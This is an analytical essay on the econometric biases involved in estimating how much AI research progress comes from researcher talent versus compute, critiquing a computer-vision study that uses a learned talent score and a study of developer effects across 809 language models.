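Economists have known about this problem since 1944, when *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (Marschak and Andrews) discussed it for ordinary firms. *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators* (Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer, 2015) explains it by dividing the unobserved part of output into two terms, ω and ε. The firm knows or can predict ω, such as the skill of its managers or the quality of a farm's soil, when it chooses its inputs, and learns ε only afterwards. Firms can respond only to ω, so only ω biases the estimates.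 *Production Functions and Productivity*, an online textbook chapter, calls this transmission bias because the firm's knowledge is transmitted into its choice of inputs.

For AI research, let ω be a project's promise after small tests. Suppose that promise is unrelated to talent, and that among equally talented teams one more unit of log compute goes with π more promise. With a perfect measure of talent, the coefficients tend to

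compute: β + π

talent: γ − πθ

With π at 0.1, the estimate for compute rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and the estimate for talent falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The talent estimate falls because a team can get a large compute budget through either its ability or a promising project. Among teams with equal budgets, the more talented ones therefore have less promising projects on average, which makes talent's contribution look smaller than it is.

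Promise may come from talent, since good researchers have better ideas. Marschak and Andrews did not separate the two. According to Zellner, Kmenta and Dreze, they described a firm's technical efficiency as depending "on the technical knowledge, the will, effort and luck" of its owner. If better ideas are part of what talented researchers contribute, they belong in γ, and only the luck of having chosen a good project belongs in ω.

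The bias can also run the other way. A manager might give extra compute to a project in trouble. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that a lab with better algorithms may need less data than its rivals to stay ahead. In research projects π is probably positive, because a failed pilot usually ends a project, but this is a judgement about how labs work, not a measurement.

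Economists have developed several remedies, but each causes difficulties in this setting. One is to compare each lab only with itself over time, which removes any advantage that stays constant. Ackerberg and colleagues report that in studies of ordinary firms this method often gives implausibly low returns to capital, possibly because looking at changes makes measurement error worse. A lab's talent changes slowly, while the noise in its record may be new each year. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.25 each year, so λ is 0.8 in a single year. The year-to-year change in noise then has a variance of 0.5. If the change in talent has a variance of only 0.1, λ falls to 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and talent's coefficient drops from 0.24 to 0.05. Griliches and Mairesse (1995), in *Production Functions*, find the same pattern across the whole literature, in which researchers trying to avoid the original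 bias used thinner and thinner slices of data and made other problems worse.

Another remedy uses an instrument, a variable that affects output only by shifting one input. Input prices are natural candidates, since firms buy less of an input when it is expensive. Whitfill and Wu use local wages for skilled workers as an instrument when they estimate how easily compute can replace researchers. They worry that a rise in researchers' productivity could increase both wages and compute per researcher. Labs would then appear to be replacing expensive researchers with compute, and the two inputs would seem easier to substitute than they are. Local wages help only if they do not reflect the quality of researchers. If the best researchers live in the most expensive cities, local wages partly measure talent, and the estimate is still confounded.

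*The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (Olley and Pakes, 1996) developed a third method, which infers ω from a firm's behaviour. If firms that expect to do well invest more, their investment reveals what they expect. An analyst could likewise infer a project's promise from the compute its lab orders. Ackerberg and colleagues stress that this works only if promise is the only unobserved reason that firms with the same capital invest different amounts. But AI labs also differ in their access to chips, their owners' wealth and their contracts with cloud companies. Even if the assumption held, the effect of staff might be impossible to estimate. When a lab assigns staff by the same rule it uses for compute, controlling for the project's promise and existing compute removes all the variation in staff. Ackerberg and colleagues found this flaw in the original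 method and proposed estimating labour's effect at a later stage.

### Samples of successful models

Most datasets contain models that someone chose to include because they set a record, appeared at a leading conference or were described in enough detail to estimate their compute. A team with little compute usually needs other strengths to get its model included, as with the accepted papers that Chen and colleagues studied.

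Suppose there are 400 teams, 100 for each combination of high or low talent and high or low compute. High talent adds one unit of output and high compute adds another. Talent and compute are unrelated in this population. If the dataset includes only teams with at least one unit of output, it leaves out the 100 that have neither advantage. All 100 remaining teams with low compute have high talent, compared with half of the 200 with high compute, so talent and compute are negatively correlated within the sample.

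Here the omitted-variable bias runs opposite to its usual direction, making compute's effect look smaller than it is. Average output is 1.5 in the high-compute teams and 1 in the low-compute teams, so compute seems to add half a unit when it actually adds one. An analyst who expected sorting to exaggerate compute's effect would correct the estimate in the wrong direction.

Measuring talent would remove the bias in this example, but only because the example leaves out luck. When luck also affects output, weak teams get into the sample when they are lucky, while strong teams get in anyway. The weak teams then look better than they are, which reduces the estimated effect of both talent and compute. If all the variables follow normal distributions, both coefficients shrink by the same proportion. Suppose that only teams with above-average output enter the sample, and that talent and compute explain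 half the variation in output. Even with a perfect measure of talent, its coefficient in the main example falls from 0.30 to 0.16, and compute's falls from 0.15 to 0.08. Compute's weight stays at a third, so the estimated split can be right even though both estimates are far too low.

Selection also weakens sorting within the sample, though it doesn't necessarily reverse it. In the same calculation, δ falls from 0.5 to 0.41. A negative correlation is more likely when sorting in the whole population is weak and luck matters little. Weak sorting among notable models is therefore not good evidence that sorting is weak in the field.

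Firms present a similar problem, since a company with a lot of capital can survive setbacks that would close a smaller one. Olley and Pakes studied the telecommunications equipment industry and found that the estimated coefficients changed markedly when they corrected for firms' entry and exit and for their choice of inputs.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* considers a related kind of selection, since it could include only models whose original papers gave enough information to estimate training compute. Its authors suspect that teams with large training runs report these details more often and also work harder to make the runs efficient, which would make compute look more productive than it is. The talent measure probably also reflects the skill needed for an efficient run, so the estimates for compute and talent could both be too high. The authors expect the bias to be small, because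 compute in their data varies by more than four orders of magnitude and efficiency varies much less. Selection on results would instead push both estimates down, and a wide range of compute does not prevent this.

### Two statistical repairs

Noise and contamination cause different errors, so an analyst might try to correct for them separately. The precise but contaminated record is a useful test of this approach. It has κ = 0.4 and var(e) = 0.25, and its uncorrected estimates are 0.24 for talent and 0.084 for compute.

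The repair for noise is to find a second measure of talent and use it as an instrument for the first. If m is based on citations, for example, the second could be based on publication venues. Suppose compute contaminates both to the same degree, but the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. What they have in common, after removing everything that compute predicts, is then r, real talent. Talent's coefficient becomes

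γ var(r) / var(r) = γ

which is 0.30, exactly right. Compute's coefficient becomes

β + γδ − γ(δ + κ) = β − γκ

which is 0.03, further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.084. The noise was pushing compute's estimate up and partly hiding the effect of contamination, so removing it makes the estimate worse. An analyst who saw talent's coefficient rise and compute's fall almost to zero might well report that compute hardly matters.

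Real track records would not meet the conditions as well. *Estimating Production Functions with Robustness Against Errors in the Proxy Variables* (Hu, Huang and Sasaki, 2019) uses two imperfect measures of productivity in a similar way, and requires them to be independent of each other once other factors are taken into account. But a single lucky paper raises both a researcher's citations and her venue record. If three fifths of the noise variance is common to both records, talent's coefficient rises only to 0.26. If both records instead depend on a private dataset, using the second record can make the estimate worse. In the dataset example above, a second record with the same dependence on the data would raise talent's coefficient from 0.35, which is already too high, to 0.42.

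A second record without contamination could solve the problem completely. Results from a contest that gives every entrant the same compute might come close. The analyst would have to put the clean record in the regression and use the contaminated one as the instrument, which gives the true values of 0.30 and 0.15. Swapping the two records still gives 0.03 for compute, because an instrument can remove noise from the record in the regression but not the part that compute explains.

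The other repair removes from the record everything correlated with compute and uses only the remainder, r + e, to measure talent. Because the remainder is uncorrelated with compute, controlling for it leaves compute's coefficient at β + γδ, or 0.30, the same figure an analyst gets by ignoring talent altogether. The procedure removes the contamination, but it also removes sorting, since it treats the higher talent at rich labs as if compute had caused it. Talent's coefficient stays at 0.24 because the procedure doesn't remove the noise.

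### What the repairs can establish

The two repairs give estimates of 0.03 and 0.30 for compute's coefficient, and the true value is 0.15. The lower estimate comes from attributing the whole link between compute and track records to sorting, and the upper from attributing it to contamination. With enough data, the true value will always lie between the two estimates if sorting and contamination are both positive and the other assumptions hold.

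The width of this range is γ(δ + κ). Both parts can be estimated: γ from the regression with the instrument, and δ + κ from the slope of the record on compute, which is 0.9 in the example. Compute's elasticity is therefore

0.03 + 0.30κ

and κ could be anything from 0 to 0.9. More observations of the same kind would not narrow this. Outside evidence on contamination would. If a separate study showed that compute caused at most half of the slope, κ could be no larger than 0.45 and compute's elasticity no larger than 0.165.

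Without such evidence, the range is too wide to forecast whether the feedback loop is possible. Combined with talent's corrected coefficient of 0.30, it puts labour's weight between 50 and 91 per cent. The thresholds for the loop, 53 to 83 per cent, all fall between those two figures.

The true elasticity can also fall outside the range. If κ is 0 except through data that always grow with compute, as in the earlier case, the two repairs give 0.30 and 0.525. Both are well above the true elasticity of 0.15 because they include the value of the data. If selection on success makes sorting negative within the sample, the error runs the other way, and the supposed upper limit, β + γδ, falls below the true elasticity.

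The table below gives the direction of each bias. Except where noted, each row assumes positive sorting, no other error and a regression that includes both inputs.

| Condition | Talent's coefficient | Compute's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst leaves out talent | Not estimated | Too high |
| Analyst leaves out compute, with talent well measured | Too high | Not estimated |
| Noisy track record | Too low | Too high |
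| Record contaminated by compute, without noise | Correct | Too low |
| Record both noisy and contaminated | Too low | Too low if κ/δ is above var(e)/var(r), too high if below |
| Unmeasured resource, unrelated to talent and compute, that raises output and the record | Too high if it matters enough for output, otherwise too low | Too low when talent's is too high, and the reverse |
| Unmeasured resource that grows with compute, with talent well measured | Correct | Too high |
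| Random error in compute figures | Too high | Too low |
| More compute for promising projects | Too low | Too high |
| Only successful models in the sample, with talent well measured | Too low | Too low |
| Second, equally contaminated record as an instrument | Correct | Too low |
| Record stripped of everything correlated with compute | Too low if the record is noisy | Too high |

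## Regressions that measure talent by authors' track records

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* is the main study that puts talent and compute in one regression. Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson wrote it in 2022, and Research Professional News (2024) reported its later publication in *Research Policy*. They were studying economic growth and needed compute's elasticity to find out whether research that uses AI depends more on equipment than other research does. They measured talent to avoid crediting compute with the work of better researchers. Their conclusion about growth still holds if their estimate for compute is too low, but an underestimate matters more to someone who wants to split the credit between talent and compute.

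### Ten years of computer vision

The dataset contains 151 computer-vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021 (148 according to an appendix). Some classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and others locate objects in photographs from the MS COCO collection. The pooled regression combines the two tasks and uses 136 models, 96 for ImageNet and 40 for MS COCO.

Output is each model's improvement over a baseline, which is the median performance of the models that other papers at the time used for comparison. A model with accuracy P has a level of technology A = P/(1 − P), which is the odds of a right answer. Its improvement g is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its odds to the baseline's. The same gain in percentage points counts for more when accuracy is already high. Going from 75 to 80 per cent raises the odds from 3 to 4, so g is 0.29. Going from 90 to 95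 per cent halves the errors and raises the odds from 9 to 19, so g is 0.75.

The estimating equation is

log g = year effect + γ log S + β log C + controls + error

S is the team's talent and C is the compute in the final training run. The year effect stands for everything that all researchers knew in that year, so the regression compares only models from the same year. This avoids the problem that talent, compute and results all grow over time, but it leaves only about ten ImageNet models a year to compare. The controls record whether a model used extra training data and whether it reimplemented earlier work.

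The logarithm of g is defined only if a model beats its baseline, and the paper does not explain how models that fell short were handled. Dropping them might account for some of the gap between 151 models and 136, and would also select the sample on success, which tends to shrink both coefficients.

### How the talent score works

The usual measures of an author's track record, citation counts and the h-index, predict a new paper's reception poorly. They also give low scores to junior researchers, who do much of the work in a young field. The study therefore trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict how many citations each paper would get and how prestigious its journal or conference would be.

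The network passes facts about a paper's authors through a stack of layers ending in a single unit, which outputs one number called human capital. Simple linear equations then predict citations and venue prestige from this number and the publication date. Because all the information about the team has to pass through this number, training makes it the best single summary of how well the team's papers do. The trained network was then run on the teams behind the vision models. The papers on those models had been removed from the training data, so the network could not have memorised their citations.

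On a separate test set of 4,081 papers, the score explained more than 55 per cent of the variation in each outcome, about four to five times as much as measures such as the h-index. Its prediction errors were at least 40 per cent smaller than those of a linear method with the same inputs.

These tests show that the score predicts citations and venues, but not that it measures talent. If compute helps papers get cited, a score that tracked only access to compute would also predict citations. The authors acknowledge that citations and journal quality may not reflect scientific merit, but they do not consider whether resources raise both.

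### Resources among the inputs

The inputs include each author's h-index, number of publications and citations over four years, for up to 20 authors. The authors also collected data on institutions, and they put those into the network too:

- the total grant funding of the authors' institutions over the previous five years
- each institution's rank in computer science
- the number of authors from universities, government and companies

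The remaining inputs are the number of authors and the publication date. Because team size is an input, the score measures the whole team's research effort, not the average member's quality.

A researcher's score can therefore change when she changes employer, even if her ability and publications stay the same. The institutional inputs reflect talent, since highly ranked departments can choose whom they hire, but they also reflect compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found that industry teams reported much more powerful hardware, and Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in language research even after controlling for year, venue and topic. Grant totals are a rougher guide to compute, because the authors could match only about half of the institutions to grant records and companies mostly buy chips with their own money.

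The institutional inputs probably matter most for junior researchers. In a test on 1,230 papers whose writers all had two or fewer earlier publications, the score still predicted citations well, while most of the usual measures had little or no predictive power. The paper presents this as a strength, which it is for predicting citations. But these researchers have hardly any track record, so the network probably relies mostly on team size and on where they work.

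Dropping the institutional inputs would not fully solve the problem, because the network learns from citations, and a paper's citations depend partly on its compute. Among the language papers that Chen and colleagues studied, 14.5 per cent of those in the top fifth by hardware were in the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of the rest. If prolific authors tend to have better hardware, the network will give them higher scores partly because of that hardware. Leaving the vision papers out of the training data does not prevent this, because the network can still apply to them a pattern it learned from other papers.

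### The estimates

The paper estimates the equation for each task and for both together, with and without a time trend. The last column below shows compute's elasticity divided by the sum of the two elasticities.

| Models | Time trend | Compute | Talent | Compute's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (96) | No | 0.111 | 0.246 | 31% |
| ImageNet (96) | Yes | 0.140 | 0.350 | 29% |
| MS COCO (40) | No | 0.246 | 0.352 | 41% |
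| MS COCO (40) | Yes | 0.253 | 0.319 | 44% |
| Pooled (136) | No | 0.145 | 0.278 | 34% |
| Pooled (136) | Yes | 0.176 | 0.298 | 37% |

In the pooled estimates, doubling compute is associated with 11 to 13 per cent more improvement over the baseline, and doubling the talent score with 21 to 23 per cent more. The talent estimates are much less precise. Without the trend, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.11 to 0.45 for talent and 0.10 to 0.19 for compute.

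Talent has the larger elasticity, but the authors' plots show a much closer link between performance and compute than between performance and talent. These findings are compatible because compute varies so much more. Among the ImageNet models it spans about four orders of magnitude. With an elasticity of 0.111, moving from the bottom of that range to the top multiplies the improvement by 2.8. The talent score would have to rise about 64-fold to do the same. (The range for MS COCO is only two orders of magnitude.)

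If labs buy their inputs in the best proportions, compute's weight is also the share of research spending that should go to compute. The paper compares its estimate of 29 to 44 per cent with official US figures for academic research, where equipment takes between 3 and 20 per cent of spending in most scientific and technical fields. It concludes that AI research depends unusually heavily on capital.

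Compute's weight depends on the unit used to measure talent, but the authors acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit and that this makes the size of their estimates hard to interpret. Suppose two teams have talent scores of 10 and 20. If the network added 15 to every score, the linear equations at the end could subtract it and predict citations equally well. The scores would then be 25 and 35, so the second team would have 40 per cent more talent than the first instead of twice as much. The regression would attribute the same difference in output to a much smaller percentage difference in talent, so the elasticity would roughly double. Doubling the pooled elasticity of 0.278 would cut compute's weight from 34 to 21 per cent.

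This does not affect compute's elasticity much, because a unit of compute has a fixed meaning. But it makes the split between talent and compute depend partly on the network's arbitrary zero point for talent.

### Robustness checks

The authors re-estimated the regressions after leaving out a few observations. For MS COCO they tried every way of dropping three models out of 40, and for the larger samples they tried a million random ways of dropping five. Most estimates stayed close to the originals, so a handful of unusual models is unlikely to explain the results. This test would not detect confounding, since confounding would affect every subsample in much the same way.

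They also compared models published within 6 or 18 months of each other instead of within a year. The pooled elasticities without a trend ranged from 0.132 to 0.150 for compute and from 0.218 to 0.294 for talent. For the one-year comparisons, the robustness table gives 0.132 for compute and 0.245 for talent, while the main results give 0.145 and 0.278. The paper says the specifications are the same and does not explain the difference. Compute's weight is 35 per cent with the robustness table's figures and 34 per cent with the main ones, so the discrepancy barely affects it.

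A third check tests the estimating equation's assumption that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. The paper adds a term for the squared gap between log talent and log compute, whose coefficient should be zero if σ is 1, and its estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1. This term comes from an approximation that is accurate only when σ is near 1. The check also uses the same talent score and compute figures, so errors in them affect it too.

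### What counts as progress

In this study, training a larger version of a known design counts as progress if accuracy rises. Compute's elasticity therefore reflects both how much compute helps researchers find better methods and how much it improves the performance of any given method.

Forecasts of a software feedback loop need only the first effect. The estimates imply a weight for labour of 56 to 71 per cent, but this range is not directly comparable with the thresholds of 53 to 83 per cent that follow from Ho and Whitfill's figures. Those thresholds concern how researchers and experimental compute combine to produce better algorithms, and the vision study measured neither experimental compute nor algorithmic progress separately.

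Whitfill and Wu do separate research compute from training compute. In one version of their model, the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how well small experiments predict large ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, x is 1,000. When a company doubles both kinds of compute, it can run only the same number of these experiments, because each one is twice as large. In a regression on final-run compute, the same change would count as a doubling of the input.

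Vision may also be a favourable field for compute because it has plenty of labelled images. If compute and data are hard to substitute for each other, extra compute helps less where data is scarce. The authors discuss this but expect their results to carry over to other fields, since companies would pay to create data for commercially important problems.

### The biases the authors discuss

The regression would count trade secrets as human capital, but they are probably not widespread in this field. As the paper points out, vision researchers publish openly, often share code and use the same software tools. But the institutional inputs make the problem worse. A secret usually belongs to a lab, and because the score depends on an author's employer, someone who has only just joined can get credit for the lab's secrets.

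The authors play down selective reporting of compute, because leading conferences encourage researchers to report their hardware and because having two ways to estimate compute let them include more papers. Still, only about 15 per cent of 2020 papers at the three language conferences that Chen and colleagues examined gave both the type and number of GPUs. However, once Chen and colleagues controlled for year, venue and topic, an institution's characteristics added little to predictions of which papers reported their hardware. If vision papers are similar, selective reporting by institution is probably not a major source of bias.

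Skill in running large jobs matters for only one of the paper's two methods of estimating compute. One method counts the operations that training requires, so it doesn't matter how well a team uses its chips. The other multiplies training time by the number and speed of the chips, often assuming that the team achieved 30 per cent of their top speed. A team that achieved 45 per cent would have used 50 per cent more compute than estimated. If teams with large runs achieve a higher percentage, this method understates how much more compute they use, and so overstates what each unit of compute achieves. The paper averages the two methods when possible, which reduces the error.

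Counting only final training runs tends to lower the estimated elasticity of compute and raise that of talent. This bias is a particular problem with this talent score because rich institutions can afford more trial runs, so the institutional part of the score may be a proxy for compute that the dataset leaves out.

### Luck, hidden ability and expected compute

The bias conditions derived earlier assumed that a track record is the sum of talent, luck and a contribution from compute. They need some adjustment here because this score is a prediction.

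Citations depend heavily on luck. Hao and colleagues found that foundation-model papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had an average of 78 citations, with a standard deviation of 312. A researcher's citation total counts a lucky hit in full, whereas the network, which trains on thousands of papers by people with similar records, gives a past hit only as much weight as such hits usually warrant. Individual teams will still be better or worse than their scores suggest, but these differences largely average out when the regression compares all the teams that score 10 with all those that score 20. The usual attenuation from luck should therefore be weaker than with a raw citation count.

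A problem remains if labs know things about researchers that the talent score misses. A manager may realise that a student with two papers is exceptional and give her a large compute budget. If she then gets a good result, the regression attributes too much of it to compute because her talent score is low. This makes compute's coefficient too high and talent's too low, as a noisy track record also does. The size of this bias depends on how often labs assign compute based on ability that public records don't reveal.

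Contamination also changes. Let ŝ and ĉ be the log talent and log compute that one would predict from a team's inputs. The log of the score is then roughly

m = ŝ + kĉ

where k is the effect of compute on citations. If compute caused all of the 61 per cent rise in citations that Chen and colleagues linked to ten times the hardware, and if the score rises in proportion to expected citations, k is about 0.2.

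The effect on the estimates depends on how well the inputs predict compute. With true elasticities of 0.30 for talent and 0.15 for compute, as in the earlier examples, perfect prediction leaves talent's coefficient correct but lowers compute's to β − γk, or 0.09. Compute's weight drops from 33 to 23 per cent. In a second case, log compute has a variance of 4 and the inputs predict only half of that variance, while predicted talent has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 with predicted compute. Talent's coefficient then falls to 0.26 and compute's to about 0.135, so compute's weight stays at about a third. Part of the score here reflects compute that a team would normally have but did not use for this model, which makes the score a noisier measure of talent.

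The authors could test which case is closer to the truth by checking how well the network's inputs predict each model's compute. If the inputs predicted it perfectly, a correction would raise compute's pooled elasticity from 0.145 to about 0.20 and its weight from 34 to 42 per cent. Contamination through expected compute could therefore matter, but on these figures, correcting for it would not turn a small role for compute into a dominant one.

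### Which errors are more plausible

The estimated elasticity of compute is more likely to be too low than too high, because the missing trial runs, the errors in estimating compute, the contaminated talent score and resources such as trade secrets all push it down. The authors also think it is an underestimate, because of measurement error and trade secrets.

The main reason to doubt the estimated elasticity of compute is that teams give more compute to designs that do well in small tests. The dataset uses the best-performing model from each paper, which is often the one the team thought worth scaling up. This selection raises the estimate, as does researcher ability that track records don't capture. Nobody has measured either effect in these data. Trial runs could also raise the estimate if larger projects use proportionally more of them.

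For talent, the errors are harder to weigh. Hidden ability, contamination and promising projects make its coefficient too low. Engineers, private data and unrecorded trial runs make it too high, because good institutions have more of them and the talent score uses information about institutions. If talent means what researchers would contribute with equal resources, the coefficient seems somewhat more likely to be too high than too low. The study's yes-or-no control for extra training data doesn't distinguish a small public dataset from an enormous private one, and the study doesn't control for engineering support at all. But the size of the error has no clear meaning without a defined unit of talent.

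The authors' view that they underestimate compute therefore doesn't necessarily apply to compute's weight. Correcting the errors in compute and removing institutional resources from talent would both raise that weight, but a different zero point for the talent score could lower it by more.

### Later studies and a better score

Later production-function studies, including Whitfill and Wu's, have tended to count people instead of rating their talent. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares the number of people in relevant US occupations with papers, patents and benchmark results over several decades.

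Douglas and Verstyuk set compute's elasticity at 0.20, based on the share of output that research organisations spend on pay, rather than estimating it from these results. Computing resources have doubled roughly every two years. With an elasticity of 0.20, that would double output every ten years, which is about how fast papers and patents have grown. For an exact match, growth in the number of researchers would have to add almost nothing, or something else would have to offset it. Benchmark results have doubled much faster, every two and a half to three years. They suggest that this is partly because AI's share of all computing has grown, while their main model holds it constant.

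Counting researchers avoids the risk that citations reflect compute as well as talent, but it ignores differences in ability. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that average quality has stayed constant, and support this by showing that pay in these occupations has exceeded average pay by a steady margin since 1970. Relative pay is weak evidence about whether the best AI researchers have improved or where they work.

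In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey methods for estimating how research inputs turn into new ideas, and warn that the results can be "highly uncertain or unreliable". One of the three also co-wrote the vision study. Their survey focuses on models of productivity growth over time, but separating a researcher's talent from her employer's resources requires a different kind of correction.

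A small change to the network might help. The existing design adds the publication date after the talent score, so the score doesn't have to account for citation differences between older and newer papers. A new version could add each paper's hardware at the same point and leave out grants, institutional rank and employer type. The score would then have to account for the citations that hardware does not.

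Controlling for compute would have been difficult in 2022 because few papers reported their hardware. Chen and colleagues have since used a language model to extract GPU types and numbers from 5,360 language papers, and by 2025 about half of the papers at the conferences they studied reported both. Their hardware figures do not include running time or repeated experiments, so the talent score would still include some of compute's effect. It would also include the effects of good engineers and private data, unless someone recorded those too.

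## Comparisons between developers at equal compute

The talent score in the vision study partly reflects where researchers work. Another design avoids this problem by comparing models that different developers trained with equal compute at about the same time, without measuring talent. If one developer's models consistently do better than the rest, the difference is its developer effect, the part of performance that all its models share after adjusting for compute and release date.

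Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson used this design in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. Their equation is

log-odds of a right answer = constant + β log C + period effect + developer effect + residual

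C is the compute used in the final training run, and its logarithm is base ten. Releases are divided into three periods. Ten major developers each have their own effect, and the others are divided into three groups by size, with small developers as the baseline.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. Dividing a developer's effect by β gives the equivalent difference in compute, in powers of ten. Microsoft has the largest effect of the ten developers, 1.407, and 10^(1.407/0.789) is about 60, so a small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to match its score. DeepSeek has the smallest effect of the ten and is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers. The same calculation for release dates gives a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency across the field, all of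 it between the first period and the second.

The estimated effects for DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to distinguish statistically from zero. OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but even if β is exactly right, the 95 per cent interval runs from about a fifth to over 500 times as efficient. OpenAI does not publish its training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimates for its models and other large proprietary models. Any error in those estimates causes a proportional error in the efficiency figure, so a model that used a tenth of the estimated compute was ten times as efficient as it seems.

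### The return to compute changes the ranking

The developer effects also depend on β, because the regression attributes to the developer whatever compute does not explain. Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression on the major developers' models alone, split at the median amount of compute. The estimate of β was 1.10 for models below the median and 0.47 for those above it. The table below uses their coefficients to express each developer's efficiency relative to Meta's.

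| Developer | All 809 models | 61 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12.7 | 9.5 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 | 18 |
| Google | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 7.4 |

In the full sample, Microsoft is nearly six times as efficient as OpenAI, but among the larger models, OpenAI is about three times as efficient as Microsoft. Treating developer effects as a measure of talent would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which company has the better researchers, depending on which models are included.

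There are too few large models to tell which column is closer to the truth. β may be lower because compute helps less at large scale. But random errors in the compute figures also lower β, and the outside estimates are mostly for large proprietary models. If those errors explain the lower β, the right-hand column attributes to those companies gains that came from their compute.

### Shares of variance

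Mertens and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. Compute explains 32 per cent in the full sample and 45 per cent among the major developers. Developer effects explain 14 to 34 per cent, depending on the sample, although the paper's introduction gives the range as 14 to 18. Shared progress over time explains 3 to 10 per cent. None of these factors explains the remaining 32 to 47 per cent.

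These figures come from a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose compute alone explains 40 per cent of the variation, developers alone explain 30 per cent, and both together explain 50 per cent. If the analyst enters compute first, compute is credited with 40 percentage points and developers with the remaining 10. If the analyst enters developers first, they are credited with 30 and compute with 20. The method averages each factor's share over the two orders, which gives compute 30 per cent and developers 20.

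The two overlap by 20 percentage points in this example, and the method gives half of that to each. They overlap when the developers with the most compute also get the most out of it, perhaps because they have the best researchers. The even split is a convention, so it isn't evidence of which of the two caused the better scores.

Compute's share of variance also differs from its return, because the share depends on how much compute varies. Suppose compute and everything else each contribute one unit of variance, so compute's share is 50 per cent. If developers' log compute were half as spread out, its contribution would fall to a quarter of a unit and its share to 20 per cent, even though a tenfold increase in compute would still raise scores by the same amount. In the data, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th. With a spread that wide, compute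 would explain a lot of the variation even if its return were modest.

### Compute's share at the frontier

The study's most quotable result is that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. This figure differs from a share of variance. Mertens and colleagues took the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5. For each model, they added up the parts of the equation and calculated compute's share of the total, which was 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5.

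That share depends on where the count starts, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10^18 arithmetic operations. Starting at 10^21 instead would give about 62 and 84 per cent.

The change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 does not depend on the starting point. The log-odds of a right answer rose by 2.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the move from Meta to OpenAI 0.3. The change in the residual subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 is less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B is relative to Meta's. (The parts do not sum exactly because of rounding.) Without the outside compute estimates, the best late model is DeepSeek V3, and compute's contribution falls to 1.5. That is still most of the total gain, which the test scores imply is about 1.8, although the study's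 table gives 2.5.

This is good evidence that frontier scores rose along with training compute. It is weaker evidence about talent, because the equation gives each developer a single effect for the whole period. If OpenAI's researchers improved greatly between 2022 and 2025, that improvement cannot appear in OpenAI's effect.

### What else makes a developer efficient

Mertens and colleagues do not claim to measure talent. They list datasets, fine-tuning methods, teacher models and engineering skill as possible sources of a developer's advantage. Developers can get much of this with money and compute.

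C leaves out experimental compute, so the regression attributes whatever a lab gains from its trial runs to the developer.

Data may matter more than any other part of the developer effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training methods between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with the gains from better public datasets over a similar period. The early dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages linked on Reddit. A recent one, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers used a trained classifier to choose pages likely to improve a model. Patel and Han write that, on a naive reading, better data engineering produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Choosing data well takes skill, but it also takes compute, staff and sometimes a lot of money to buy it.

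A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities but took 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. If C counts only the small model's compute, a developer that made all its models this way would look about thirty times as efficient as it was. The same article cites Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, as an example of what synthetic training data can achieve. Microsoft has one of the two largest developer effects in the full sample. If many of its models in the sample are Phi models, its efficiency partly reflects compute that someone else's model, or a larger model of its own, had already used.

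Developers also aim at different tests. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and they suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and looked for models that did unexpectedly well on particular tests. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark for identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A regression on the coding benchmark would therefore make Anthropic look more efficient than a regression on the photograph benchmark would.

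### Talent that the developer effect misses

All these resources make a developer effect larger than the part of it that comes from talent. Talent's total contribution could still be larger than the developer effect, because some of what good researchers contribute is counted in other terms of the equation.

Suppose a company has two teams that release equal numbers of models. One team's models are ten times as efficient as a small developer's, and the other team's only match the small developer's. The company's effect is the average of the two on a logarithmic scale, about 3.2 times. The difference between the teams goes into the residual, even if it comes entirely from talent.

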